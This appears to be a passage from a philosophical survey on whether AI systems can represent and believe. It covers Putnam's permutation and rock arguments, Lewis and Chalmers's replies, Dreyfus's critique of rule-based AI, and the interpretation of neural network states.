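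Twin Earth raises a similar difficulty, because "water" has the same conceptual role for Ava and her double. At most, then, this role could be a kind of narrow content. A text-only model might share part of that content with us, but it could not share all of it, because Block's version of the theory also includes the links from perception to thought and from thought to action.

Many theories of representation instead require a state to carry information about something, to affect what the system does by carrying that information, and to be capable of error. According to Millière and Buckner, text arguably gives language models indirect information about the world, because people's dealings with the world shaped what they wrote. It is harder to explain what makes a model's state wrong about the world, because training a model to predict text seems to give its states only the function of keeping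 track of text.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Coelho Mollo and Millière, bases its answer mainly on a later stage of training, when people rate a model's answers and engineers adjust the model to produce more of what they prefer. If the raters prefer true answers, this training can favour internal states because they carry correct information about the world. Those states would then have the function of carrying correct information, and could fail at it. But raters can also prefer answers that merely sound convincing, and the training might then favour states that track what people find convincing.

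Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such states amount to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Such reference would at least make a model's states true or false, and a state must be one or the other to be a belief.

Putnam's objection to the typing machine is weaker against a system that perceives and acts. Suppose a model controls a robot in an orchard. It sees apples through a camera, picks them with a mechanical arm, and would stop picking if the apples disappeared. It could also name a new kind of fruit without finding the name in any text. If we moved this robot to Twin Earth, XYZ would begin to cause the states that guided how it handled liquids. After a few years, there might be a good case that those states were about XYZ. A text-only model moved there without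 further training would have no such contact with XYZ, and its word "water" would presumably still refer to H₂O.

Even with cameras, what the robot's words refer to would still depend on its surroundings and on other speakers. Like Ava, it could not tell H₂O from XYZ by sight, and it might need experts to tell it which trees were elms. Many current chatbots fall between the robot and Putnam's machine, because they can examine photographs, search the web and run programs. Such a chatbot could find out that a disease had wiped out the world's apples, but usually only if someone had photographed the trees or written about them.

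## Does a system's formal structure settle what it computes and believes?

Ava and her double mean different things by "water" because they live on different planets. Putnam also thought that formal structure fails to settle a great deal about a single system in a single place. Between 1977 and 1988 he argued that we could change what all of someone's words refer to without making any true sentence false, that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain kind, and that two people can share a belief without sharing any computational state.

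### Moving the planets round

Suppose someone uses a language with three names and two predicates to talk only about Venus, Mars and the Moon. The last column of the table reinterprets every name and predicate by replacing Venus with Mars, Mars with the Moon, and the Moon with Venus.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Venus" | Venus | Mars |
| "Mars" | Mars | the Moon |
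| "the Moon" | the Moon | Venus |
| "is a planet" | Venus, Mars | Mars, the Moon |
| "is smaller than" | Moon–Mars, Moon–Venus, Mars–Venus | Venus–Moon, Venus–Mars, Moon–Mars |

Every sentence keeps its truth value. "Mars is smaller than Venus" is now about the Moon and Mars, and it is still true because they are one of the new pairs. "The Moon is a planet" is still false because "the Moon" now refers to Venus, and "is a planet" no longer applies to Venus. "The Moon is smaller than every planet" is still true.

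Mathematicians call such a reshuffle a permutation, and the argument works with any number of objects. If a name's old referent belonged to a predicate's old set, the name's new referent belongs to the predicate's new set, because the permutation moved both. The truth of sentences with "not", "and" or "every" depends only on facts of this kind. Three objects have six orderings, so this language has five rival interpretations. With ten named objects, it would have over three million.

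The result carries over to Hintikka's model of belief. In the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam chooses a separate permutation for each possible world and proves that the same sentences can stay true in every world even though their predicates apply to different things. The proof requires only that in some world, some predicate applies to some things but not to everything.

Suppose Ava's beliefs leave open two worlds, one in which Venus and Mars are shining and one in which only Venus is. She then believes that Venus is shining and has no opinion about whether Mars is. Suppose we now permute the references in both worlds, so that "Venus" refers to Mars and "Mars" refers to the Moon. "Is shining" then applies to Mars and the Moon in the first world and to Mars alone in the second. "Venus is shining" is still true in both worlds, and "Mars is shining" is still true only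 in the first, so every report of what Ava believes keeps its truth value. If we use the same permutation in each world, this includes reports that follow one object from world to world, such as "There is something that Ava believes is shining". If the permutations differ, we must also redraw Hintikka's world-lines to preserve those reports.

Putnam reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" by sorting possible worlds into three groups. The first group has at least one cat on a mat and at least one tree with cherries, and there "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. The second group also has a cat on a mat, but none of its trees has cherries, and there both words keep their usual reference. In all other worlds, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks. The sentence is true in exactly the same worlds as before, but in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries.

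This interpretation looks contrived because we had to mention cats and cherries to state it. Putnam replied that this depends on which words we take as basic. Someone whose basic words had the strange references would need an equally clumsy definition to explain what our words refer to.

Putnam's argument is a bigger problem for some theories of content than for others. Field and Fodor derive the content of a belief from what its parts refer to, so they need something to rule out the permutations. Stalnaker takes the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds. Since Putnam's permutations leave each sentence true in the same worlds, Stalnaker can say that Ava's belief has not changed.

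McClamrock's example, taken from Rey, of punched cards that Carter and Spassky read differently is also a problem for Stalnaker. Carter might read a card as meaning that Brezhnev will accept a limit on bombs, which events at the arms talks in Vienna would make true or false. Spassky might read the same card as meaning that White should move a knight, and the talks would be irrelevant. So the two readings differ on which possible worlds would make the computer right.

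McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms gives some reason to doubt that a long run of a complicated program would make sense as both diplomacy and chess. A permutation of the objects always supplies a second reading, but the key to it can be as long as the list of objects. Rey's example is more worrying because both readings are supposed to be useful to somebody, though such pairs of readings are probably rare. But their rarity doesn't help a theory on which the computer's formal states alone determine what it represents, because that theory gives no reason to prefer a short key to a long one.

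### Does causation fix the interpretation?

Putnam drew the much larger conclusion that an ideal scientific theory, one that is consistent, elegant and correct about everything anyone could observe, cannot be false. We would normally say that it might be. But a consistent theory is true of some collection of objects, real or mathematical. If the world contains enough things, we can pair them off with the objects in that collection and interpret the theory's words accordingly, and the theory will be true of the world.

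Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, traces Putnam's argument to a view of reference that works well on a small scale. A detective who says that "Jack the Ripper" did certain things thereby introduces a name for whoever did them. His hypothesis may be false, because his other words already refer to things. Global descriptivism, as Lewis calls it, holds that our whole vocabulary gets its reference in this way, all at once, from whatever makes our total theory true. He points out that this view makes almost any consistent theory, ideal or not, true of almost any world.

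Likewise, if a robot's stored sentences meant whatever made them true, the skylight robot could store "It is raining" on a dry day and still be right. An interpreter who assumes that believers are mostly right therefore needs some other constraint on what the sentences mean, because otherwise any stored sentences would satisfy the assumption.

Causation is the natural candidate for fixing what a word refers to. On this view, "Venus" refers to Venus because light from Venus leads Ava to use the word, while Mars has no such connection with it. Putnam replied that this only adds more theory, because "causes" is another word, and a permutation can change what it applies to along with everything else. "Venus causes Ava to say 'Venus'" will then be true because Mars stands in some strange relation to the word. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical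 realism*, causality had seemed to anchor language in reality, but on Putnam's view it becomes just another relation open to interpretation.

Lewis answers that Putnam has misunderstood the constraint. It requires the word and the planet to actually be causally connected, not just that the *sentence* about causation come out true under some interpretation. For example, light travels from Venus to Ava's eyes whatever anyone means by "light".

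Lewis explains that the dispute can still go on forever because a sceptic can always ask how the words in the latest answer got their reference. Repeating the previous answer begs the question, and giving a new one lets the sceptic ask again. Lewis thinks a philosopher could lose this debate and still have stated the correct theory, in words that refer for the reason the theory gives.

Lewis is right, and his point is especially clear for machines. The cable between the skylight robot and its moisture sensor is there whether or not the robot has a theory of cables. Putnam's argument works only against the idea that we fix reference by deciding what our words refer to, because such a decision would itself need interpretation. However, Lewis's distinction does not settle which causal connections matter. Defenders of the causal reply must still answer the disjunction problem, since rain and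 the hose are both causally connected to the robot's symbol.

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Most of the classes we could sort things into are miscellaneous. A few correspond to real similarities, and these are more eligible to be what our words refer to. Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things form a better class than metal things, metal things a better class than green things, and green things a better class than "grue" things. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if we examine them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis thinks that the best classes are those that physics discovers, such as things with a given mass or charge, and that other classes are better the more briefly we can define them in terms of those. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making our theory true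 against giving its words eligible referents.

This rules out cherries as the referents of "cat", because the class whose members are cherries in one world and cats in another requires a much longer definition. Lewis admits that it leaves some cases unsettled, such as whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, which are almost equally eligible.

Lewis's constraint commits him to an objective division between natural and arbitrary classes. Bas van Fraassen, in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this commitment "anti-nominalism", and Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky". Lewis replied that anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in such a division, since physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental. How far Lewis relied on the constraint is also doubtful. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, points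 to Lewis's many other writings on language, in which conventions of use determine what words mean.

For a machine, naturalness rules out the wild interpretations but often leaves the plausible ones. It does not settle whether the museum robot's symbol means rain or water on the roof. If anything, it favours water, because water is easier to define in physical terms. It also does not obviously settle whether to prefer Carter's reading of the cards or Spassky's. If someone typed in the cards to report on the talks in Vienna, that purpose is a better reason than naturalness to prefer Carter's.

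### A rock that runs every program

The permutation argument assumes that we know which symbols a system contains and how it processes them. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that even this depends on interpretation. His argument was about finite-state automata, abstract machines with a fixed list of states and rules that give the next state, like the machine tables in his own early theory of mind.

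Putnam claimed that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation reaches the rock from outside, so its exact physical condition is never the same twice. Putnam divided seven minutes into seven intervals and called the range of conditions that the rock passes through in each interval s₁, s₂ and so on.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
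|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can now define state *a* of the rock as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and state *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We can do the same for any automaton that takes no input, however many states it has. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one.

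Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't produce the right outputs. He claimed that any system with the right outward behaviour runs every automaton that would produce that behaviour. Functionalists had hoped to improve on behaviourism by also requiring the right internal states, but if Putnam is right, any system with the right behaviour already meets that requirement.

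Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* without giving a detailed construction. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

Chalmers (1996) gives the most thorough reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He objects that the rock merely happened to go through the right sequence. A system runs an automaton only if it *would* also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. Chalmers does not object that *a* and *b* are unnatural states, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural ones. Lewis, who believed in such a distinction, could have used that objection.

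The rock fails to implement the automaton in two ways. First, if someone had warmed it at 12:03, its condition would have changed, and nothing in Putnam's construction guarantees that it would still have gone from *a* to *b*. Putnam's proof that one state determines the next uses information about what reaches the rock during the later interval, which Chalmers thinks is cheating. Second, an automaton usually has rules for states that it does not enter on a particular run, and the rock must satisfy those too. If C leads to D, something about the rock must make it true that it would go to D if it were in C.

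### Clocks, dials and separate parts

Chalmers then shows that adding a clock and a dial to the rock meets both objections. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the automaton's run from its usual starting state. If that run leaves out state C, the clock's states with the dial at 2 stand for a run that starts from C, and further dial settings cover any states still missing. Each transition is now reliable, and the rock with a clock and a dial really does run every automaton that takes no inputs.

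His explanation is that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. They follow one fixed path from each starting point, while a person would have thought or acted differently if something else had happened to her.

Adding inputs makes the mapping harder, because the system must also be such that it would respond correctly to inputs it never receives. But a system that records all its inputs enters a different state after each possible series of inputs, and we can match each record to the state the automaton would be in after the same series. The settings of a dial can be matched to the automaton's remaining states. Any system with a dial, a record and the right outward behaviour therefore runs *every* automaton with that behaviour.

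Chalmers admits that this is strange. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives. A second machine works out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. Once we add a dial and a record to the first machine, it counts as running the second machine's automaton. Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a conversation, might similarly count as running the automaton of an intelligent speaker.

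Chalmers concludes that we should describe a physical system with an automaton whose states are lists of smaller states, rather than one whose states have no parts. Each item on the list corresponds to a separate region of the system. For example, an automaton might have two switches, X and Y. At each step, X takes Y's previous position, and Y takes the opposite of X's previous position. If both start at 0, the switches go through 00, 01, 11 and 10, then return to 00. A rock can go through four states in that order if we group its physical states suitably. But to run this automaton, the rock must have one region for X and another for Y, and changing the region for Y would have to change X's next position, whatever position X was in.

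A fake implementation would need every part to keep a record of all the other parts, which the parts of a rock don't do. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. An automaton that could describe a brain would have vastly more parts, so the records in its fake implementation would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second.

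This is a convincing answer to the claim that everything runs every program, but it is less successful as a complete definition of running one. Giant imitations remain logically possible, and Chalmers thinks they should not count. He suggests requiring each transition to have a uniform cause, but says he doesn't know how to spell this out. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can keep moving the same data from one place to another.

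### What the reply leaves open

Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes the more limited claim that over a limited time every open system goes through the states of an automaton as it runs a particular program on a particular input. He thinks this is enough to create a problem for anyone who says that running a program makes a machine conscious. Tim Maudlin had asked in 1989 how disconnecting part of a machine could affect the machine's experience if that part would have done nothing anyway. If it could not, what the machine *would* have done seems irrelevant to its experience, and the rock is again a candidate for consciousness.

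The objection is weak for belief, whether or not it succeeds for consciousness. Someone who believes that the museum is shut would change her plans if she had been going there, and would be surprised to see visitors coming out. A recording of her movements on a day when the subject never came up has none of these dispositions. They are a large part of what we ascribe to her when we say she has the belief, so there is good reason to consider them in deciding which systems have beliefs.

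Searle expected someone to find a stricter definition of computation that excluded his wall, but he thought it would not help. His deeper objection is that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. We define a carburettor by its physical effects, which is why nobody could make one out of pigeons, but we define a computer by an assignment of 0s and 1s, which somebody has to make. On this view we can't discover that the brain contains sentences in a language of thought, because a state is a sentence only for someone who uses it as one.

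Chalmers's definition answers part of this, because it requires a pattern of causes among separate parts, and such a pattern can exist before anyone assigns numbers to it. But an observer may still have a choice of descriptions. Suppose an electrical gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0, because the output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0. The gate's behaviour is objective, and so is its fit with both descriptions. Its physics does not make either description the correct one, though what the rest of the machine does with the output might.

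Chalmers accepts that one system can run several automata, and thinks that a powerful computer running two AI programs might have two minds. He says the same of the Chinese room, where the man's brain and the marks on paper have different causal organisations. Oron Shagrir argues that, under Chalmers's theory and its rivals, the laws of nature allow a single system to run different complex automata at the same time. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several different minds. This result is much less extreme than every rock having a mind, but it is odd if the same physical events are responsible for all of the system's minds.

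A theory of implementation does not explain what a system's states are about. Even if Rey's computer runs exactly one program, Carter and Spassky can both still read its cards.

### One belief, many programs

In the main text of *Representation and Reality*, Putnam makes a case against functionalism that is separate from his argument about rocks. He had once argued that mental states can't be types of brain state, since creatures with very different brains can be in pain, and he now applied the same reasoning to programs. People and other possible creatures can all believe that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood, even if their concepts, memories and ways of reasoning are very different. Putnam saw no reason to expect them all to be in the same computational state.

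Suppose Ava has counted eleven cats from her window, her blind neighbour has heard them fighting at night, and a third person, who has never met a cat, has read the council's figures. All three believe there are many cats nearby, though they acquired the belief in different ways and will draw different conclusions from it. A robot might store the same information as pins on a map. We may find no state common to every believer's program, only the fact that each of them has the belief.

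A functionalist could try to define an equivalence between the different states. But what each person means by "cat" depends partly on her surroundings and on other speakers, so the definition would have to include those too. It would also need a rule for sameness of meaning, and Putnam had found no such rule in the case of "grug". He thought we decide whether two people mean the same thing by judging what it is reasonable for each to think, and that a formal account of such judgements would have to be an account of human reason in general.

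A functionalist can reply that each particular belief can still be a computational state of the person or robot that has it. Ava's belief might be a stored symbol, her neighbour's belief a different symbol, and the robot's belief a map. Similarly, every banknote is a piece of paper or plastic even though no physical property makes something money. This reply is consistent, but it gives up on explaining in computational terms what the three states have in common.

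Lewis's version of functionalism, in which everyday psychology defines mental states, looks for what believers have in common at a higher level of description. Two chess programs can both defend a bishop without sharing a line of code. The three cat-believers might all keep a pet bird indoors, advise a friend with an allergy against moving in, and change their minds if a careful survey found only one cat. Putnam would object that no such list is true of every believer, since what each one does depends on everything else she thinks. The objection is fair if the functionalist wants an exact definition, but an approximate role may be enough to explain and predict what people do, as it is for most kinds that psychologists study.

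Fodor's reply is the best of these. On his theory, a stored representation is about cats because of its causal relations to the world, whatever program processes it. Two believers with different programs can therefore share a belief about cats, as long as each has a representation connected to cats in the right way. The reply depends on his account of which connections are the right ones, and that account has the serious problems described in previous sections.

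Putnam's argument does little damage to McClamrock's cognitivist either, because he offers only a sufficient condition for having a mind. It does refute the theory Putnam himself held in the 1960s, that to believe something is to be in one particular state of a machine table. The argument also favours machines, because if human believers need not share a program, we can't dismiss an artificial system just for having a program unlike ours.

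### Reading a neural network

Anyone who interprets a neural network faces all of these problems. Two networks can give the same answers with different weights, so we can't expect to find a belief in the same place in both. A researcher who is free to group a network's internal states however she likes, after seeing what it did, can find almost any pattern she is looking for, much as Putnam could with his rock.

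Suppose a network runs the museum. It reads forecasts, has a camera and a moisture sensor, and controls the skylight. Researchers suspect that a certain pattern in its internal activity represents rain.

The researchers could begin by switching the pattern on and off. If the network closes the skylight when they switch the pattern on, and leaves it open in a downpour when they switch the pattern off, then the pattern has a causal role in the network and is not just a grouping that the researchers imposed. This is close to Chalmers's test, since it shows what would have happened if one part had been different and the others had stayed the same. But it shows little about what the pattern refers to. A pattern that stood for water on the roof would produce the same results, and so might one that stood for an order to close the skylight.

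Causal links with the surroundings rule out stranger interpretations, such as Mars or the bishop on a chessboard, because neither affects the pattern. Rain affects it through the camera, the sensor and the forecasts, and the hose affects it only through the sensor. Training history can settle which of these two the pattern was supposed to track if engineers trained the network on both and corrected it when it confused them, but not if no hose ever appeared in training.

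How the network uses a pattern can help show whether it represents rain or just water on the roof, when the other evidence can't. A network that only closes a skylight doesn't need to distinguish rain from a hose, but one that also advises visitors to take umbrellas, expects the street to be wet and turns off the garden sprinklers does. If the same pattern guides all of these decisions, and the network stops relying on it as soon as the camera shows a neighbour with a hose, rain is a much better interpretation than water on the roof. An interpreter could still defend the other reading by attributing odd desires to the network, such as wanting visitors to carry umbrellas whenever the roof is wet. But she would have to invent a new desire for each task, and changing the network's training or instructions would soon show whether it had them.

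## Can everything a believer relies on be written down as beliefs? Dreyfus's objection

The network that runs the museum uses one fact, that it is raining, to make decisions about a skylight, umbrellas and a garden sprinkler. In the 1960s and 1970s, most AI researchers expected to give machines this kind of flexibility by storing a great many facts, with rules for using them. Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, thought they would fail. He argued that people can use facts sensibly only because they have skills that are not beliefs and that nobody can write down as beliefs. If he was right, even a complete list of Ava's beliefs would leave out the skills she needs to have any beliefs at all.

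### Four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attributed four assumptions to AI researchers:

- Biological: the brain processes information in separate steps, with something like on/off switches.
- Psychological: the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
- Epistemological: formal rules can express all knowledge, whether or not people actually follow those rules.
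- Ontological: everything that matters to intelligent behaviour consists of elements that we can identify without knowing the context.

Negru (2013), in *Intentionality and Background*, sets out Dreyfus's answers. The biological assumption mattered least, since few AI researchers still held it by 1972. Dreyfus rejected it because he thought the brain works with continuously varying quantities. Against the psychological assumption, he argued that we can describe a person as a physical system, or as someone acting in a world that means something to her, and that we don't need a third level between these, at which a mind follows rules. Cognitive scientists posit this level because they think it explains behaviour that the other two do not. Dreyfus's argument means they have to prove this, but it doesn't rule out that they could.

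The epistemological assumption is easier to defend. Astronomers predict the paths of planets by solving equations that the planets themselves don't solve, and perhaps we could find rules that predict what people do by habit. One argument for this is that a person's body obeys physical laws, and a computer could in principle simulate any system that does, so it could reproduce whatever the person does. Dreyfus replied that a simulation of the brain of a man ordering lunch would calculate with ions and voltages, not hamburgers and prices, so its success would not show that there are any rules for ordering lunch. Another argument is that linguists have found formal rules for grammar. But people also understand vague remarks that follow no rules, because they know the situation, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think that a formal theory could cover this.

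Most of his case depends on rejecting the ontological assumption. A chess program can start from pieces and squares, which are the same whatever the players are planning. Everyday objects are harder to divide into such units. Wittgenstein thought it made no sense to speak in absolute terms of a chair's simple parts. A carpenter might list its joints and a removal firm its height and weight, and neither list is more basic than the other.

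### Rules for a warm classroom

Suppose a teacher follows the rule "If the room gets too warm, open a window." One day workmen are drilling outside while her pupils take an exam, so she should leave the windows shut. We could add an exception for noise, but then she has to judge how much noise is too much and whether quiet matters more than fresh air. A further rule might tell her how to judge this, but it would have exceptions too. Dreyfus concluded, as Wittgenstein had, that she would always need another rule unless at some point she could see what to do without one.

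Lewis Carroll described a purer case in 1895. Ava believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the street is wet. Suppose she could conclude that the street is wet only if she also believed that those two beliefs together imply it. She would then need another belief, that all three together imply it, and so on for ever. At some point she has to draw the conclusion without relying on a further belief.

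So nobody could rely on beliefs alone, but computational models already allow for this. In Konolige's model, for example, an agent's inference rules are not among the sentences it believes. A computer running the model needs no further rule for applying them, because its circuits carry out the instructions. A cognitivist can therefore accept the regress argument and say that the skills that end the regress are programs.

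Dreyfus answered that a circuit can carry out an instruction without judgement only if it can detect the relevant condition without judgement. "Too warm" might mean that a thermometer reads above 26 degrees, but nobody has a similar definition of "too noisy for an exam". The cognitivist's reply therefore seems to need the ontological assumption, that we can break every situation down into elements that are the same in every context. Whether we can is largely an empirical question, and AI researchers soon had to face it.

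One version of this difficulty is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. Dreyfus (2007) explains in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that when something in the world changes, a program that keeps a description of the world must determine which parts of the description are still true and which it might have to update. A person in a classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners and attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. She takes for granted that what she writes on the board won't affect the windows, even if she writes "open windows".

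A program that reasons from stored sentences can't assume this unless somebody has written it in. If it stores 1,000 facts about the room and can perform 100 actions, its programmers might need 100,000 statements, each recording that a certain action leaves a certain fact unchanged. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that nothing changes unless a rule specifies the change. The programmers then don't need separate statements about the blackboard and the windows, but somebody still has to think of every effect that needs a rule, such as that opening a window can let in a wasp or a wind that blows exam papers off a desk.

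Dreyfus was mainly interested in this wider problem of knowing which facts matter. In 1973 Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, proposed that a program should store a "frame" for each familiar type of situation, such as a child's birthday party. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with the frame problem.) The frame lists what is always true of such situations and fills in the rest with default assumptions. Dreyfus objected that the program must first recognise the situation as a birthday party, which requires picking out the relevant facts. If it needs another frame to do that, the result is a regress of frames.

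The program could escape this regress if it could recognise situations without consulting a frame, much as people recognise faces. But symbolic programs were poor at recognising patterns, and some relevant facts do not belong to any pattern. Bettors usually consider a horse's age, past performance, jockey and competition. In Dreyfus's example, the horse may also be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. Experienced bettors can see that such a fact matters when they hear of it, even if nobody had listed it beforehand.

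Fodor, one of cognitivism's main defenders, conceded in 1983 that nobody had any idea how a computation could bring a person's whole system of beliefs to bear on one question. Dreyfus took this as a sign that something was wrong with the whole approach, though it could also have meant that the field was young.

### Husserl, Fodor and the hammer

Dreyfus thought philosophers had tried this before. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology in the early twentieth century, wanted to describe experience from the point of view of the person who has it. To do so he "bracketed" the world, making no use of any belief about whether the things people experience exist. Fodor's methodological solipsism asks psychologists to do something similar. In the introduction to a 1982 anthology, which McClamrock quotes at length, Dreyfus argued that the two projects have the same weakness.

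Once we set the world aside, only representations and the rules that connect them are left. For Husserl, seeing something as a house involves expecting it to have a back, and not expecting it to disappear. It also leaves some things open, such as the colour of the side we can't see. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart find the same structure in Minsky's frames, which have fixed features and default assumptions.

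Husserl's former assistant Martin Heidegger objected that people mostly deal with things by using them. A carpenter who is hammering doesn't think of the hammer as an object with a certain weight and function. She is using a bodily skill, which makes sense only in a setting that includes nails, boards, customers and the purpose of building something. Husserl replied that this background is a system of beliefs so familiar that we no longer notice them, and that philosophers could make them explicit. He spent twenty-five years trying to do this for everyday objects and kept having to include more of what people know about the world. At seventy-five he called himself a perpetual beginner and phenomenology an "infinite task".

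Dreyfus expected AI researchers to do no better than Husserl, because he thought that they too would have to turn practical know-how into a list of beliefs. Husserl did have to do this, since he said that the background consists of beliefs. It is less clear that Fodor has to, because a cognitivist can treat the carpenter's skill as a program that she runs and not as something she believes.

McIntyre (1986), in *Husserl and the Representational Theory of Mind*, objects to the parallel on different grounds, denying that Husserl was a computationalist. He agrees that Husserl and Fodor both set the world aside and both want an account of thinking that would apply to any thinker, whatever it was made of. Husserl wrote that counting must have the same structure whether people, angels or devils do it. But a computer's operations depend on the shapes of its symbols, while Husserl's rules connect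 experiences according to what they are experiences of. For example, someone who takes an object for a tree expects its far side to be black or brown because she takes it for a tree. Husserl also argued that no number of meaningless sensations could add up to a meaning. He denied that phenomenology was a kind of mathematics, although he left open whether a mathematical theory of experience could exist alongside it.

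Husserl had his own regress argument against symbols in the mind. If an inner symbol represents a house only because the thinker interprets it that way, then her interpretation requires a second symbol, and so on. Fodor's theory avoids the regress because a computer can process symbols without interpreting them. Husserl avoided it by holding that meanings represent things by their nature, the sort of theory Putnam called magical.

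McIntyre's reading fits the passages he quotes better than Dreyfus's does. If it is right, Heidegger could have refuted Husserl's theory of meaning without refuting Fodor's. Dreyfus can still say that Husserl and Fodor both tried to explain intelligence by rules relating one representation to another, and that neither has explained how a person knows which representations matter at a given moment.

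### Cutting the grass and cutting the cake

Searle came to a similar view by thinking about language. In *Intentionality* (1983) he argued that beliefs and other intentional states depend on what he called the Background, a set of skills and capacities that do not represent anything. The word "cut" has the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake". Yet someone who drives a lawnmower over a cake, or stabs a lawn with a knife, has not done what he was told. We could add instructions to rule out such mistakes, but someone could misunderstand those too. Searle concluded that a sentence or a belief has definite truth conditions only for someone who has the right Background.

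This affects theories of content as well as theories of intelligence. If Searle is right, two people could store the same sentences, connected in the same way, and mean different things by them because they have different skills.

Searle and Dreyfus disagree about where the skills are. Searle thinks that a person's Background is in her brain, so even a brain in a vat could have one. Dreyfus thinks the skills exist only in a person's dealings with actual tools, rooms and people. As Negru explains, Dreyfus cares about the body as a person's means of encountering the world, not about its biology. A robot with the right kind of body and upbringing could therefore have what he thinks computers lack, whatever it was made of, and in this respect he is less hostile to machines than Searle.

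### McClamrock's three replies

McClamrock finds three different objections in Dreyfus's writings, and he takes the third most seriously.

The first is about holism. What a representation means may depend on its connections with everything else a person thinks. McClamrock's concept of a house is connected with guilty memories of breaking a neighbour's window, and indirectly with his beliefs about moral philosophy. There seems to be no principled way to decide which connections are essential to the concept. McClamrock considers this a deep problem, but thinks it has little to do with skills or with Husserl. It shows that a complete account of someone's background would be extremely complicated, but it doesn't show that the background consists of something other than representations. "A big set is still a set," he writes. He also thinks we could at least start on such an account, because we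 know that the connection of "water" with "drinkable" matters more than its connection with "baseball".

That is a good reply to the argument that there is too much to write down. It doesn't help with the racing bet, though, because the difficulty there is picking out the relevant fact, which gets harder as the set grows.

McClamrock's second reply concerns skills. Dreyfus pointed out that skilled people who are asked how they do something often recite the rules they followed as beginners, even though they may no longer use them. Someone learning a dance may tell herself to move the right foot back and then the left foot, but she stops doing so once she has learned it. McClamrock agrees that what people say about their own skills is poor evidence, since they often make it up. But for the same reason, people's failure to notice themselves following rules doesn't show that they follow none.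 Cognitive scientists routinely posit rules that nobody is conscious of, and whether such rules explain skills will depend on how the research turns out.

The Dreyfus brothers later gave a better argument, based on researchers' attempts to state what a child knows about how liquids and solids behave. The resulting formulas were so complicated that it was hard to believe a child had them in her mind. The brothers suggest that our everyday understanding of physics may not rest on a theory, and that children may just learn, over years of play, to recognise typical cases and respond to them. This is plausible but not decisive, because unconscious processes can be complicated too. A theory of how the eye and brain judge distance, for example, would also look unlike anything in a child's mind.

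The third objection is that perception connects us with the world in a way that bracketing leaves out. Dreyfus wrote that perceptual skills, unlike abstract meanings, "cannot be entertained apart from some particular activation". McClamrock considers two interpretations. The first is only that some mental states normally occur when something stimulates our senses, which is true but not a problem for cognitivists. The second is that what a perceptual state represents depends partly on the real properties it responds to. McClamrock accepts this second claim, which he had argued for with his example of the two Bobs.

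He therefore gives up the idea that we can ignore the world completely, but he thinks psychologists would not have to wait for all the other sciences to finish, as Fodor had feared. To explain how perceptual states are connected with colours and shapes, they might need only optics and a theory of the senses. An account of meaning would then have three parts: what a thought refers to, how perception ties it to observable properties, and how it interacts with other thoughts. Bracketing leaves only the third. McClamrock says he doesn't know whether splitting up the notion of meaning this way will make it more precise or lead us to abandon it.

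This reply seems right but incomplete, and it brings cognitivism closer to the robot reply to Searle. Dreyfus also had in mind the teacher's sense that the room is stuffy and that she should do something about it. Optics can help explain why she sees a window, but not why she sees it as something to open.

### Putnam's doubts about general intelligence

In 1988 the journal *Daedalus* published the Dreyfus brothers' essay alongside Hilary Putnam's *Much Ado About Not Very Much*. Putnam asked whether AI had taught us anything important about the mind, and was inclined to answer no. Lokhorst's *Has Artificial Intelligence Taught Us Anything of Importance About the Mind?* (1995) quotes Putnam's view that AI had produced much of interest to computer science but "nothing that sheds any real light on the mind".

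Putnam's doubts about formalising intelligence centre on learning from experience. Suppose that, as far as he knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. This might suggest the rule that nobody in Emerson Hall speaks Inuit. If an Inuit speaker walks in, we don't predict that she will lose the ability, because we also know that people don't forget a language by entering a building. Both generalisations fit all the evidence, so a program needs some way to choose between them. People do this by drawing on an enormous amount of other knowledge, and Putnam saw little prospect of a formal method that would do the same.

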